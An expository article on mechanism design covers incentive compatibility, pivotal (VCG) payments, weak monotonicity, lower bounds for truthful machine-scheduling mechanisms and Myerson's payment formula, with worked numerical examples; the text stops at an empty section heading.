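# Monotonicity and incentive compatibility in mechanism design

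## Reports, rules and payments

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies group decisions in which the relevant facts are private to the people concerned. Voters know which candidate they prefer and bidders know what a painting is worth to them, but the organiser of the election or auction has to ask them. A person who knows how the organiser will use her answer may do better with a false one. A procedure is incentive compatible if nobody can ever do better by answering falsely. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written for the economics prize that Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared that year, dates the field to Hurwicz's work of 1960 and the notion of incentive compatibility to a paper he published in 1972.

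A decision rule is monotone if, roughly, whenever one person changes her report, the outcome either stays the same or moves in the direction of the change. Under fairly broad conditions, a monotone rule can be made incentive compatible, meaning that with suitable payments no one gains by misreporting. Monotonicity is usually much easier to check than incentive compatibility.

### Agents, types and rules

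A finite group of agents has to settle on one outcome from a set $A$. Each agent's type is her private information about how much she likes the various outcomes. The domain is the set of types she might have. Everyone knows the domain, and she may report any type in it, true or not. For example, if bidders in an auction can throw away goods they don't want, the domain excludes types that value a bundle less than a smaller bundle contained in it. The size of the domain matters a good deal, because each extra type gives the agent another possible lie and adds another kind of agent who might want to lie.

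A rule is a function $f$ that takes one report from each agent and returns an outcome. Economists also call it a social choice function or, when the outcome is a division of goods, an allocation rule.

Settings with and without payments need different tools. In the setting with payments, agent $i$'s type specifies how much each outcome $a$ is worth to her in money, written $v_i(a)$. If the group chooses $a$ and she pays $p_i$, her utility is $v_i(a) - p_i$. This form, called quasi-linear utility, assumes that what an outcome is worth to someone does not depend on how much she has already paid. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, describe a voter who violates this assumption. He would pay 22 dollars to have option B instead of C, and 32 to have A instead of B, but only 50 (rather than 54) to have A instead of C, because spending the first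 22 leaves him poorer and less willing to spend more. The assumption is probably harmless for sums that are small relative to people's wealth.

In the setting without payments, a type is only a ranking of the outcomes. Elections and the assignment of school places are examples. A ranking shows that a voter prefers $a$ to $b$, but not by how much.

A mechanism is a rule together with the payments it attaches to each profile of reports, if there are any. Write $v_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except $i$. A mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every agent $i$, every true type $v_i$, every false report $v_i'$ and every $v_{-i}$,

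$$v_i(a) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i(a') - p_i(v_i', v_{-i}),$$

where $a$ is the outcome when she reports $v_i$ and $a'$ the outcome when she reports $v_i'$. With rankings the payments drop out, and the condition is that she likes $a$ at least as well as $a'$. A voter who can break it gains from what Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, calls strategic voting: she secures an outcome she prefers by misrepresenting her preferences.

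Because the condition must hold for every $v_{-i}$, telling the truth is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for the agent whatever the others do, even if they lie. She need not guess how anyone else will behave, and, as Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) point out in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, the planner need not understand the agents' psychology beyond basic self-interest. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker, requiring only that truth be best on average given the agent's beliefs about the others. Here, "incentive compatibility" without "Bayesian" means strategy-proofness.

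The revelation principle allows theorists to focus on mechanisms that ask people directly for their types, even though real institutions use many other procedures, such as rounds of bidding and sealed offers. If any procedure gives every agent a dominant strategy, then a strategy-proof mechanism exists that leads to the same outcomes and payments. The new mechanism asks for types and plays each agent's strategy from the original procedure on her behalf, so a false report only makes it play a move that she could have made herself and had no reason to make. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, writes that nobody can gain by "lying to himself". Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the new mechanism may also have untruthful equilibria with different outcomes. Like most of the literature, they deal with this by assuming that an agent who has nothing to gain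 from a lie tells the truth.

### The library and the pool

Suppose a town can build a library or a pool but not both. Ann values the library at 30, Ben values the pool at 20, and Cal values the pool at 5. Each values the other project at 0. The rule adds up the reported values for each project and picks the one with the larger total, choosing the library if there is a tie. If all three report truthfully, the library wins, 30 to 25.

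Without payments, Ben can do better by reporting 30. The pool then wins by 35 to 30, and he gets a pool worth 20 to him instead of nothing. Any report above 25 would have the same result. Ann has the same reason to exaggerate, and once both do, the totals no longer measure what the projects are worth.

A majority vote would prevent this, because with two options no voter can gain by voting against the one she prefers. But votes don't measure how much Ann cares, so the pool would win by two votes to one, and the town would get something worth 25 instead of something worth 30.

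Payments allow the town to use the amounts and still get honest answers. The pivotal payment charges each agent for the loss that her report causes the others. To compute it, take the most that the others could have had from any outcome, by their own reports, and subtract what they get from the outcome $a$ that the rule actually picks:

$$p_i = \max_{b \in A} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a).$$

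Ann and Cal together report 30 for the library and 5 for the pool. If Ben repeats his lie and it changes the decision to the pool, he owes 30 − 5 = 25 for a pool worth 20 to him. This leaves him 5 worse off than if he had told the truth, in which case the library would be built and he would pay nothing. Cal would also lose by changing the result, since he would have to report more than 10 and would then owe 10 for a pool worth 5 to him.

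Ann's truthful report does change the result, so she pays 25 and ends up 5 better off. Lowering her report to 26 would gain her nothing, since the library would still win and she would still pay 25. If she reported less than 25, the library would not be chosen.

The argument works for any number of agents and outcomes. Under pivotal payments, agent $i$'s utility from outcome $a$ is

$$v_i(a) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a) \; - \; \max_{b \in A} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b).$$

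Her own report has no effect on the last term. The other two terms add up to the total value of $a$, counting her true value and the others' reported values. The rule picks the outcome that maximises the reported total, so if she reports truthfully, it maximises this sum and therefore her payoff. The same argument holds if the last term is replaced by any other that depends only on the others' reports. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives the proof in that general form, for what economists call Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms. In the sale of a single item, the winner's pivotal payment is the second-highest bid, the price that William Vickrey proposed in 1961. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 found mechanisms of this kind for public projects. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the result surprised economists, who had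 generally believed that people would never reveal what a public good was worth to them.

Strategy-proofness only rules out gains from misreporting by one agent acting alone. Tideman and Tullock concede at the outset that suitably designed coalitions can still exploit the process. In the library example, if Ben and Cal both report 40, the pool would still win if either report were removed, so neither is pivotal and they get their pool without paying.

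Ann's payment of 25 must leave the group, because people who expect a share of it have a reason to push it up. If the town split her payment equally between Ben and Cal, Ben could gain by reporting 24 instead of 20. The library would still win, by 30 to 29, but Ann would owe 29 and Ben's share would rise from 12.50 to 14.50. Tideman and Tullock conclude that the town must waste the money or give it to non-voters, though they think an equal division would do very little harm with more than a hundred or so voters.

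### One agent and a list of prices

Tideman and Tullock also describe the pivotal payment as an offer. Each voter can accept the outcome that would occur without her, or change it by paying the net loss that the others report. Her own report does not affect these terms. The same is true of every strategy-proof mechanism with payments.

When everyone else's reports are fixed, a strategy-proof mechanism must charge Ben the same amount for any two reports that lead to the same outcome. Suppose two reports, $v$ and $v'$, lead to the same outcome, but he pays more after reporting $v$. If $v$ is his true type, he can report $v'$ instead and get the same outcome for less money, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof.

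A scheme that charges the winners what they said the project was worth fails here. Ann would owe whatever she reported, and the library would be built whether she reported 30 or 26, so she would naturally report 26.

It follows that once the others have reported, there is a single price $p_a$ for each outcome $a$ that the agent can bring about. Strategy-proofness also requires the rule to give each type an outcome that maximizes $v(a) - p_a$ among these outcomes. If some type did better with another of them, an agent of that type would send the report that leads to it. Conversely, if the prices do not depend on her report and the rule always chooses a maximizing outcome for the type she reports, she cannot gain by lying. A lie can only get her another outcome at its fixed price, and the one she gets by telling the truth is at least as good. Nisan proves both directions.

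These are the prices that the three residents face when the others report truthfully:

| Agent | Price of library | Price of pool | Value less price, library | Value less price, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 25 | 0 | −5 |
| Cal | 0 | 10 | 0 | −5 |

In each row, the rule selects the library, which is the better buy. The two prices affect this comparison only through the difference between them. If the town charged Ben 3 more whatever it built, he would be poorer but would have no new reason to lie.

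Economists call this result the taxation principle. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces it back at least to Peter Hammond in 1979 and takes the name from Roger Guesnerie's 1981 work. V. N. Burkov and Enaleev published their own version in 1985. They belonged to a Soviet school that, according to Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), neither cited Western mechanism design nor was cited by it in its early years.

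Without payments, the list of prices becomes a menu, the set of outcomes an agent can bring about by varying her report while the others' reports stay fixed. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when every agent always gets her favourite item from her menu. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) credits this theorem to Hammond. The town's adding-up rule without payments fails this test. Ben's menu contains both projects, since he can get the pool by reporting more than 25, but he gets the library when he reports truthfully, even though he prefers the pool.

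Serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a set order and each takes her favourite of the places still free, is strategy-proof. An applicant can't influence which places are free when her turn comes, and an honest ranking gets her the best of them. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, suggest explaining more complicated mechanisms in the same way, by describing each participant's menu, the set of options she could get given what the others report. Their reason is that real participants in strategy-proof mechanisms often misreport their preferences, possibly because they can't see that doing so doesn't help them.

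The list of prices makes the theory a great deal simpler. The other agents matter to Ben only through the prices they set for him, so one can study a single agent with a domain $D$, a rule $f$ from $D$ to outcomes and a payment function $p$ on $D$, and ask whether

$$v(f(v)) - p(v) \;\ge\; v(f(v')) - p(v') \quad \text{for all } v, v' \in D.$$

Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006) set the problem up this way in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*. A rule is implementable if some payment function satisfies all of these inequalities. A rule for many agents is implementable when, for every agent and every fixed set of reports from the others, the resulting one-agent rule is implementable.

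Some rules cannot be made incentive compatible by any payments. Suppose the town builds the project with the smaller total. With Ann at 30 and Cal at 5, Ben gets the pool if he reports 20 and the library if he reports 30. If he truly values the pool at 20, he will report 20 only if the pool costs him at most 20 more than the library. If he truly values it at 30, he will report 30 only if the pool costs him at least 30 more, and no prices satisfy both conditions.

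Two inequalities were enough in that case, but in general there is one for every ordered pair of types. A designer may also care about rules for which no formula like the pivotal payment is available, because she wants revenue or fairness, or because the outcome with the largest total value is too hard to compute. The question is then whether one can tell from the rule alone, without finding the payments, that truthful reporting can be made optimal. The simplest candidate for such a test is weak monotonicity, which says that if an agent's changed report moves the outcome from $a$ to $b$, her reported value of $b$ minus that of $a$ has not fallen. When agents report only rankings and there are no payments, the corresponding question is whether Maskin monotonicity, a condition on how the outcome may respond when rankings change, is enough to make the rule strategy-proof.

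## Weak monotonicity and why every incentive-compatible rule has it

Fix the reports of everyone except one agent. Suppose that she gets outcome $a$ if she reports $v$ and outcome $b$ if she reports $v'$. The rule is weakly monotone if, for every such pair of reports,

$$v'(b) - v'(a) \;\ge\; v(b) - v(a).$$

In words, her reported value for $b$ minus her reported value for $a$ must not have fallen. A rule for many agents is weakly monotone if this holds for each agent, whatever the others report.

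Every implementable rule is weakly monotone. To see why, take a strategy-proof mechanism that uses the rule, and let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the prices it sets for this agent. An agent of type $v$ must not gain by reporting $v'$, and an agent of type $v'$ must not gain by reporting $v$:

$$v(a) - p_a \;\ge\; v(b) - p_b, \qquad\quad v'(b) - p_b \;\ge\; v'(a) - p_a.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels both prices, since each appears on both sides, and leaves $v(a) + v'(b) \ge v(b) + v'(a)$. This is weak monotonicity with the terms rearranged.

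Bikhchandani and colleagues write the same proof in a way that keeps the prices in view:

$$v'(b) - v'(a) \;\ge\; p_b - p_a \;\ge\; v(b) - v(a).$$

The extra charge for $b$ must be high enough that type $v$ stays with $a$ and low enough that type $v'$ still takes $b$. If $b$'s advantage over $a$ is smaller for $v'$ than for $v$, no such charge exists. The rule that builds the project with the smaller total fails for this reason. When Ben changed his report so that the library's advantage over the pool fell from −20 to −30, the outcome switched from the pool to the library.

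### Differences and levels

Weak monotonicity depends only on the difference between an agent's values for two outcomes. Suppose the rule chooses $a$ when an agent reports 10 for $a$ and 8 for $b$. If she instead reports 3 for $a$ and 5 for $b$, her value for $b$ falls, but $b$'s advantage over $a$ rises from −2 to 2, so the outcome may change to $b$. If she instead reports 20 for $a$ and 15 for $b$, her value for $b$ almost doubles, but its advantage over $a$ falls to −5, so the outcome cannot change to $b$.

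The reason is that utility is quasi-linear. An agent who faces a list of prices chooses by comparing value minus price across outcomes, and adding 100 to her value for every outcome does not affect the comparison. Weak monotonicity still allows the outcome to change, because the inequality holds with equality. But if the outcome does change, the price difference must exactly equal the difference in her values, so she is indifferent between the two outcomes.

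The condition also says nothing directly about what happens when several agents change their reports together. An example from Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Supplement to “Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation”*, shows how odd the result can look. Two agents can each receive a service or go without. Each agent's price is twice the other's reported value minus 10, and she gets the service if her own value exceeds that price. When both value it at 9, the price is 8 and both get it. When both value it at 11, the price is 12 and neither does. Both wanted the service more and both lost it, yet the mechanism is strategy-proof, because nobody can affect her own price. (A related condition that Kevin Roberts introduced in 1979 does cover simultaneous changes.)

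The rule that maximises total value should pass the test, since the pivotal payments make it truthful. One can also check it directly. Let $g(a)$ be the sum of the other agents' reported values for $a$. If the rule picks $a$ when she reports $v$ and $b$ when she reports $v'$, then

$$v(a) + g(a) \;\ge\; v(b) + g(b), \qquad\quad v'(b) + g(b) \;\ge\; v'(a) + g(a).$$

Adding these cancels $g$, just as adding the truth-telling inequalities cancelled the prices. In the library example, the decision switches to the pool once Ben reports more than 25 for it, and a higher report never switches it back.

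### A rule that fails the test

The max–min rule picks the outcome in which the worst-off agent has the highest value. Economists call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, and it seems a reasonable choice for a designer who cares about fairness. But no payments can make it truthful. Bikhchandani and colleagues show this in their supplement with two reports from a single agent.

Two agents are to receive one object each, $a$ or $b$. Agent 2 values $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 2. Agent 1 first reports 4 for $a$ and 10 for $b$, and then 0.5 for $a$ and 2 for $b$.

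| Agent 1's values for $a$ and $b$ | Lowest value if agent 1 gets $a$ | Lowest value if agent 1 gets $b$ | Agent 1 receives | Agent 1's value of $b$ minus $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10 | 2 | 1 | $a$ | 6 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | $b$ | 1.5 |

With the first report, agent 2 is the worse off of the two under either allocation, so the rule gives her the object she prefers, $b$, and agent 1 gets $a$. With the second report, agent 1 would be the worse off if she got $a$, and the rule gives her $b$. Agent 1's advantage from $b$ over $a$ has fallen from 6 to 1.5, yet the rule has moved her from $a$ to $b$.

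Without payments, an agent with values 4 for $a$ and 10 for $b$ would pretend to have values 0.5 and 2. To stop her, the mechanism would have to charge at least 6 more for $b$ than for $a$. But an agent with true values 0.5 and 2 would pay at most 1.5 more for $b$, so she would then pretend to have values 4 and 10. The problem is that the max–min rule responds to the levels of the reported values. It helps whoever reports low values for everything, and an agent can do that without changing which object she claims to prefer or by how much.

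If even one pair of reports violates weak monotonicity, no payment scheme can make the rule incentive compatible. A rule that satisfies weak monotonicity for every pair of reports is implementable on many domains, but not all.

### Scheduling tasks on machines

The same reasoning can show that no truthful mechanism, known or unknown, achieves a particular goal. The best-known case comes from *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, in which Nisan and Ronen (2001) studied algorithms whose inputs come from self-interested participants. Their motivating example was computers on the internet, which have different owners and will probably act in their owners' interests.

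In their problem, an organiser divides a set of tasks among $n$ machines. Machine $i$ needs time $t_{ij}$ for task $j$, and only its owner knows these times. The machines are "unrelated", meaning one machine may be faster than another at some tasks and slower at others. The organiser wants to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes. Each owner wants to maximise the payment she receives minus the time her machine spends working.

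Pivotal payments don't solve this problem, because they work for the rule that minimises total working time. That rule gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time for it, and pays the owner the second-shortest reported time. Suppose there are ten machines and ten tasks, and each task takes 1 hour on machine 1 and 1.01 hours on any other. The rule gives every task to machine 1, which works for 10 hours, although giving each machine one task would finish the job in 1.01 hours. Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, uses an example of this form to show that the makespan can be almost $n$ times the minimum.

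The rule can't do worse than this, because its makespan is at most its total working time, which is at most the total working time of the best schedule. That total is at most $n$ times the best makespan. A mechanism's approximation ratio is the worst-case ratio between its makespan and the best possible one, so this mechanism's ratio is $n$. Nisan and Ronen asked whether any truthful mechanism could do better.

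#### The lemma

Since the times are costs, the inequality in weak monotonicity changes direction. Consider one machine and fix the reports of the others. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the machine gets task $j$ when it reports times $t$, and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x'_j$ be the same for the report $t'$. Weak monotonicity then becomes

$$\sum_j (x'_j - x_j)(t'_j - t_j) \;\le\; 0.$$

Suppose the machine now reports shorter times for some of the tasks it has, longer times for some of the tasks it doesn't have, and the same times for the rest. By the lemma, its assignment stays the same for every task whose reported time has changed.

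No term in the sum can be negative. If the machine lost a task that had become faster, both factors would be negative and the term would be positive. If it gained a task that had become slower, both factors would be positive and so would the term. Tasks whose times haven't changed contribute zero. Since the sum can't be positive, every term must be zero, so no task whose time changed has moved.

This makes sense because the machine's owner already preferred her bundle of tasks at the payments offered, and the change has made that bundle more attractive relative to the alternatives.

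#### No truthful mechanism beats a ratio of 2

Nisan and Ronen used this lemma to prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below 2. Mu'alem and Schapira (2018), in *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness*, give a shorter version of the argument with two machines and three tasks. These are the times, in hours:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1, first report | 1 | 100 | 1 |
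| Machine 1, second report | 0 | 100 | 1.01 |
| Machine 2 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a truthful mechanism has a ratio below 2. With machine 1's first report, the best makespan is 2, so the mechanism cannot afford to let any task take 100 hours. It must give task 1 to machine 1 and task 2 to machine 2. Task 3 can go to either. Say it goes to machine 2. (If it goes to machine 1, the same argument works with the machines swapped.)

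Now machine 1 sends its second report. Task 1, which it had, takes less time than before, and task 3, which it didn't have, takes more. By the lemma, machine 1 keeps task 1 and still doesn't get task 3. Machine 2 therefore does task 3, and it works for 2 hours unless the mechanism moves task 2 to machine 1, which would be a very bad choice. But machine 1 could have done tasks 1 and 3 in 1.01 hours while machine 2 did task 2 in 1 hour. The ratio is at least 2/1.01, or about 1.98, and replacing 1.01 with a number closer to 1 brings it arbitrarily close to 2.

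The owner of machine 1 would need an extra payment of at least 1.01 to take on task 3. If the mechanism offered this much, she would have had a reason to claim task 3 with her first report, when it took her machine only 1 hour.

The bound also holds for any larger number of machines, since one can add machines that are extremely slow at every task. For two machines the bound is exact, because the mechanism that minimises total working time has a ratio of 2.

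### The Nisan–Ronen conjecture

For more than two machines, the lower bound of 2 was far below the upper bound of $n$. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that the upper bound was tight, so that no deterministic truthful mechanism could improve on the simple one that ignores the makespan. Over about two decades, researchers slowly raised the lower bound to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and then 3. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2020) then proved the first lower bound that grows with the number of machines, $1 + \sqrt{n-1}$, in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*.

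The lemma only controls the tasks of the machine whose report has changed. With two machines, this settles the other machine's tasks as well, but with three or more, the other machines may trade tasks among themselves. Mu'alem and Schapira show how easy the problem would be without such trades by considering strongly monotone rules, for which the difference in value must strictly rise whenever the outcome changes. A trade between other machines leaves the reporting machine's difference at zero, so a strongly monotone rule can't make such a trade in response to a change in that machine's report.

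Suppose there are $n$ machines and $n^2$ tasks, each of which takes 1 hour on any machine. Some machine $i$ must get at least $n$ tasks. For each of the other machines in turn, we lower the times for its assigned tasks to 0. Under strong monotonicity, the whole allocation stays the same at every step. We then do the same for all but $n$ of machine $i$'s tasks. Machine $i$ still has $n$ hours of work, but giving each machine one of these $n$ tasks would achieve a makespan of 1. This proves the bound of $n$ for strongly monotone rules. The argument doesn't extend to rules that are only weakly monotone, because they could reassign tasks after each step.

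*A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) shows that the best possible ratio for deterministic truthful mechanisms is exactly $n$, however much computing time they use. If the organiser knew the true times, she could find the best schedule given enough computing time, and a fast algorithm could get within a factor of 2. The rest of the loss comes from having to give the owners a reason to be honest.

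Their proof avoids the problem of trades by using tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. If one machine doesn't get the task, the other must. They then look for a machine, called the root, that shares one task with each of the other $n-1$ machines. Each of those machines needs about the same time $z$ for its shared task. By weak monotonicity, each shared task has a threshold, and the root gets the task if its reported time is below the threshold and loses it if its time is above.

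The proof needs the root to have two properties. First, its thresholds must add up to at least about $(n-1)z$. An averaging argument shows that such a root exists. For any task shared by two machines, the threshold of one, as a function of the other's time, is roughly the inverse of the other's threshold function, so when one machine's thresholds are low, the other's are high. Averaged over the possible times, the two thresholds add up to at least twice the time. Some machine's thresholds must therefore have a sum at least as large as the average.

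The second property is that the root still gets every shared task when its times for all of them are simultaneously just below the thresholds. This is much harder to prove because the thresholds may move when several times change together. The proof uses a very large number of tasks for each pair of machines, induction on the number of machines, and an earlier classification of the truthful mechanisms for two machines and two tasks.

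Once both properties hold, the root spends almost $(n-1)z$ hours on tasks that the other machines could have finished in parallel in about $z$. This gives a ratio of nearly $n-1$, and the lemma raises it to nearly $n$. The construction includes one more task that only the root can do, and it initially takes the root no time. Now suppose the root's report changes so that this task takes $z$ and all the shared tasks take slightly less time than before. The root has to keep the extra task, so that task contributes nothing to the sum in the lemma. Because the shared tasks have all become faster, the root keeps them too. It now works for almost $nz$ hours, when a makespan of about $z$ was possible.

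These lower bounds rely only on the fact that every truthful mechanism is weakly monotone. If every weakly monotone rule has a ratio of at least $n$, then so does every truthful mechanism, even if some weakly monotone rules are not implementable. Christodoulou and colleagues note that the converse is also true in scheduling, but that a lower bound doesn't need it. Someone building a mechanism, however, has to know that there are payments that make the chosen rule truthful.

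### Randomised mechanisms

Randomisation helps, though less than researchers had hoped. Nisan and Ronen found a randomised mechanism for two machines with an approximation ratio of 7/4, while deterministic truthful mechanisms can't do better than 2. Their mechanism is universally truthful, meaning that it picks at random among deterministic truthful mechanisms, so no owner can gain by lying even after seeing which one was picked. Truthfulness in expectation is a weaker requirement, under which honesty only has to maximise the owner's expected utility.

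The lemma gives a limit here as well. Mu'alem and Schapira use $n$ machines, each with a task of its own that takes it 1 hour and that no other machine can do quickly, plus one common task that takes 1 hour on any machine. A deterministic mechanism with a reasonable ratio gives the common task to some machine. Now pick a machine at random, lower the time for its own task to 0, and slightly raise its time for the common task. With probability $1 - 1/n$, this is not the machine that had the common task, and the lemma prevents it from getting it. The makespan is then at least 2 when about 1 was possible. On average the ratio is at least about

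$$2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) + \frac{1}{n} \;=\; 2 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

A lottery over deterministic truthful mechanisms can't do better than this average, so it must have a ratio of at least $2 - 1/n$ in some case. Mu'alem and Schapira prove the same bound for truthfulness in expectation. Weak monotonicity still applies there, with $x_j$ now the probability that the machine gets task $j$, because we can add two inequalities about expected utilities as before.

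This bound stays below 2, while the best known mechanisms' ratios grew in proportion to $n$. In September 2026, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues proved in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* a lower bound of about $0.086(n-1)$ for universally truthful mechanisms that choose from a finite or countable list. They also found a universally truthful mechanism whose ratio is close to $n/2$ when $n$ is large.

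Two months later, the same group raised the lower bound to $(n+1)/2$ and extended it to every mechanism that is truthful in expectation (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026, *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*). They report developing the proof in long discussions with AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, reached the same bound by a different route, and so did Li. For large $n$, randomisation can therefore roughly halve the ratio but cannot reduce it further.

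To explain where the number comes from, Li again uses a root machine that shares one task with each of the other machines and has one task of its own. Every task takes 1 hour on any machine that can do it. If the mechanism treated each shared task separately and had no reason to favour either machine, the root would get each one with probability 1/2. Its expected load would be $1 + (n-1)/2 = (n+1)/2$, although a makespan of 1 is possible. A mechanism that took all the tasks into account might give the shared tasks to the other machines because the root already has work. The hard part of all three proofs is showing that truthfulness prevents a mechanism from exploiting this. The proofs use the truth-telling inequalities with the payments left in, which carry more information than weak monotonicity alone.

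For seven or more machines, Li also gives a mechanism that is truthful in expectation and has a ratio of exactly $(n+1)/2$. The best ratio is about 1.506 for two machines and exactly 2 for three. The exact values for four, five and six machines are still unknown.

All these limits depend on each owner having a separate private time for every task. If the task sizes are public and each owner's only secret is her machine's speed, a truthful mechanism can achieve the best possible makespan, given enough computing time.

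## Types described by one number

Scheduling is much easier when an owner's only secret is the speed of her machine, because a single number describes her type. For such types, weak monotonicity is sufficient as well as necessary, and there is an explicit formula for the payments.

Suppose that each unit of a good is worth $v$ to an agent, and that only she knows $v$. When she reports $v$, the rule gives her a quantity $x(v)$, which is worth $v \cdot x(v)$ to her. The quantity could be a number of identical items, or the probability that she wins a single item. For a machine, it is the amount of work, and $v$ is minus the time that a unit of work takes. Weak monotonicity for two reports $v$ and $v'$ then becomes

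$$(v' - v)\,\bigl(x(v') - x(v)\bigr) \;\ge\; 0,$$

so the quantity must not fall when the reported value rises. In scheduling, an owner who reports a slower machine must never get more work.

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved that this condition is enough while looking for the auction that earns a seller the most when she doesn't know the bidders' values. His theorem concerns Bayesian incentive compatibility, so his $x(v)$ is a bidder's chance of winning, averaged over the others' possible values. Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) proves the version for strategy-proofness, which holds the others' reports fixed.

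### The payment formula

Let 0 be the lowest possible value. The payment is

$$p(v) \;=\; v \cdot x(v) \;-\; \int_0^v x(z)\,dz.$$

On a graph of the quantity against the reported value, $v \cdot x(v)$ is the area of a rectangle of width $v$ and height $x(v)$. The agent pays the part of this area above the curve. If she tells the truth, her utility is the rest, which is the area under the curve from 0 to $v$.

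Now suppose her true value is $v$ but she reports $w$. She gets $x(w)$ and pays $p(w)$, which leaves her with $(v - w)\,x(w)$ plus the area under the curve up to $w$. Subtracting this from her truthful utility gives the cost of the lie:

$$\int_w^v \bigl(x(z) - x(w)\bigr)\,dz.$$

If she understates her value, $w$ is below $v$ and the quantity at every point between them is at least $x(w)$, so the integral can't be negative. If she overstates it, the quantity between them is at most $x(w)$, but the integral runs from the larger number to the smaller one, so it still can't be negative. In both cases, her loss from lying is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height $x(w)$, from one value to the other.

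For example, suppose an agent's chance of winning an item is 0 if she reports less than 2, one half if she reports at least 2 but less than 5, and 1 if she reports 5 or more. Her payment is the area of the rectangle, which is her report times her chance of winning, minus the area under the curve up to her report. If she reports 3, she pays 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If she reports 5, she pays 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Reports in the same range lead to the same payment, so if she reports 8, she also pays 8 − 4.5 = 3.5.

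| Report | Chance of winning | Payment | Utility if her value is 3 | Utility if her value is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 2 to below 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

An agent with a value of 3 does best by telling the truth. Reporting 6 would leave her worse off by 1, the area of the strip between heights 1/2 and 1 from 3 to 5. An agent with a value of exactly 5, the threshold, is indifferent between the half chance and certainty. An agent with any higher value strictly prefers certainty.

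When the quantity rises in jumps, there is a quicker way to find the payment. The lecture notes in University of Bonn's *Algorithmic Game Theory* multiply the size of each jump by the report at which it happens and add up the results. Here the first half chance costs 2 × 1/2 = 1, and the second costs 5 × 1/2 = 2.5. The agent buys each slice of probability at the lowest value that would have got it for her. (The payment of 1 is an average. The seller could instead charge her 2 if she wins and nothing if she loses.)

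### Winning and losing

In many mechanisms, an agent either wins or loses. Under a monotone rule, each agent then loses below some threshold bid and wins above it. University of Edinburgh's *Single-Parameter Domains* calls this threshold the critical value. If losers pay nothing, the mechanism is truthful exactly when the rule is monotone and every winner pays her critical value. When the highest bidder wins, her critical value is the highest competing bid, so charging it gives Vickrey's second-price auction. With a reserve price, the winner pays the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. A first-price auction uses the same monotone rule, but the winner pays her own bid, so she has a reason to bid less than her value.

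The same reasoning applies to a public project that costs 100, which the town builds if the residents' reported values total more than 100. Suppose two residents each value it at 80. Each has a critical value of 20, because when the other reports 80, the project goes ahead if she reports more than 20. Together they pay 40, so the town has to find the other 60 elsewhere. Monotonicity guarantees that some payments make truthful reporting optimal, but not that those payments cover the project's cost.

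### Why the seller has no other choice of payments

An agent's truthful utility $U(v)$ is what she ends up with after paying. Take two values $v < w$. Neither type may gain by imitating the other, which gives

$$(w - v)\,x(v) \;\le\; U(w) - U(v) \;\le\; (w - v)\,x(w).$$

Myerson divides the range of values into small steps and adds up these inequalities. As the steps shrink, both bounds approach the area under the curve, so truthful utility must equal that area plus a constant. The curve therefore determines the payments, except that the same amount can be added to the payment for every report. This also holds in many settings with more dimensions.

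Under the revenue-equivalence theorem, two auctions earn the seller the same amount on average if they always give the item to the same bidder and leave each bidder's lowest type equally well off. A first-price auction can therefore earn as much as a second-price auction, even though the winner pays her own bid instead of the second-highest. Bidders in a first-price auction bid less than their values, and if the bidder with the highest value still wins, their lower bids exactly offset the difference in pricing on average.

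The seller now only has to choose a non-decreasing $x$. Suppose there is one buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Giving type $v$ a slightly higher probability of getting the item raises that type's payment by $v$ per unit of probability, but it also adds to the area under the curve for every higher type, so those types pay less. Weighted by how likely the higher types are relative to type $v$, this loss is $10 - v$. The net gain is $2v - 10$, which is positive only when $v$ is above 5. The seller therefore earns the most by offering the item at a price of 5, which brings in 2.5 on average.

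The rule with thresholds at 2 and 5 earns less. The buyer pays 1 with probability 0.3 and 3.5 with probability 0.5, for an average of 2.05. Selling half chances to buyers with values between 2 and 5 brings in 0.3 on average, but the seller loses 0.75 because buyers with values above 5 now pay 3.5 instead of 5.

### Single-crossing

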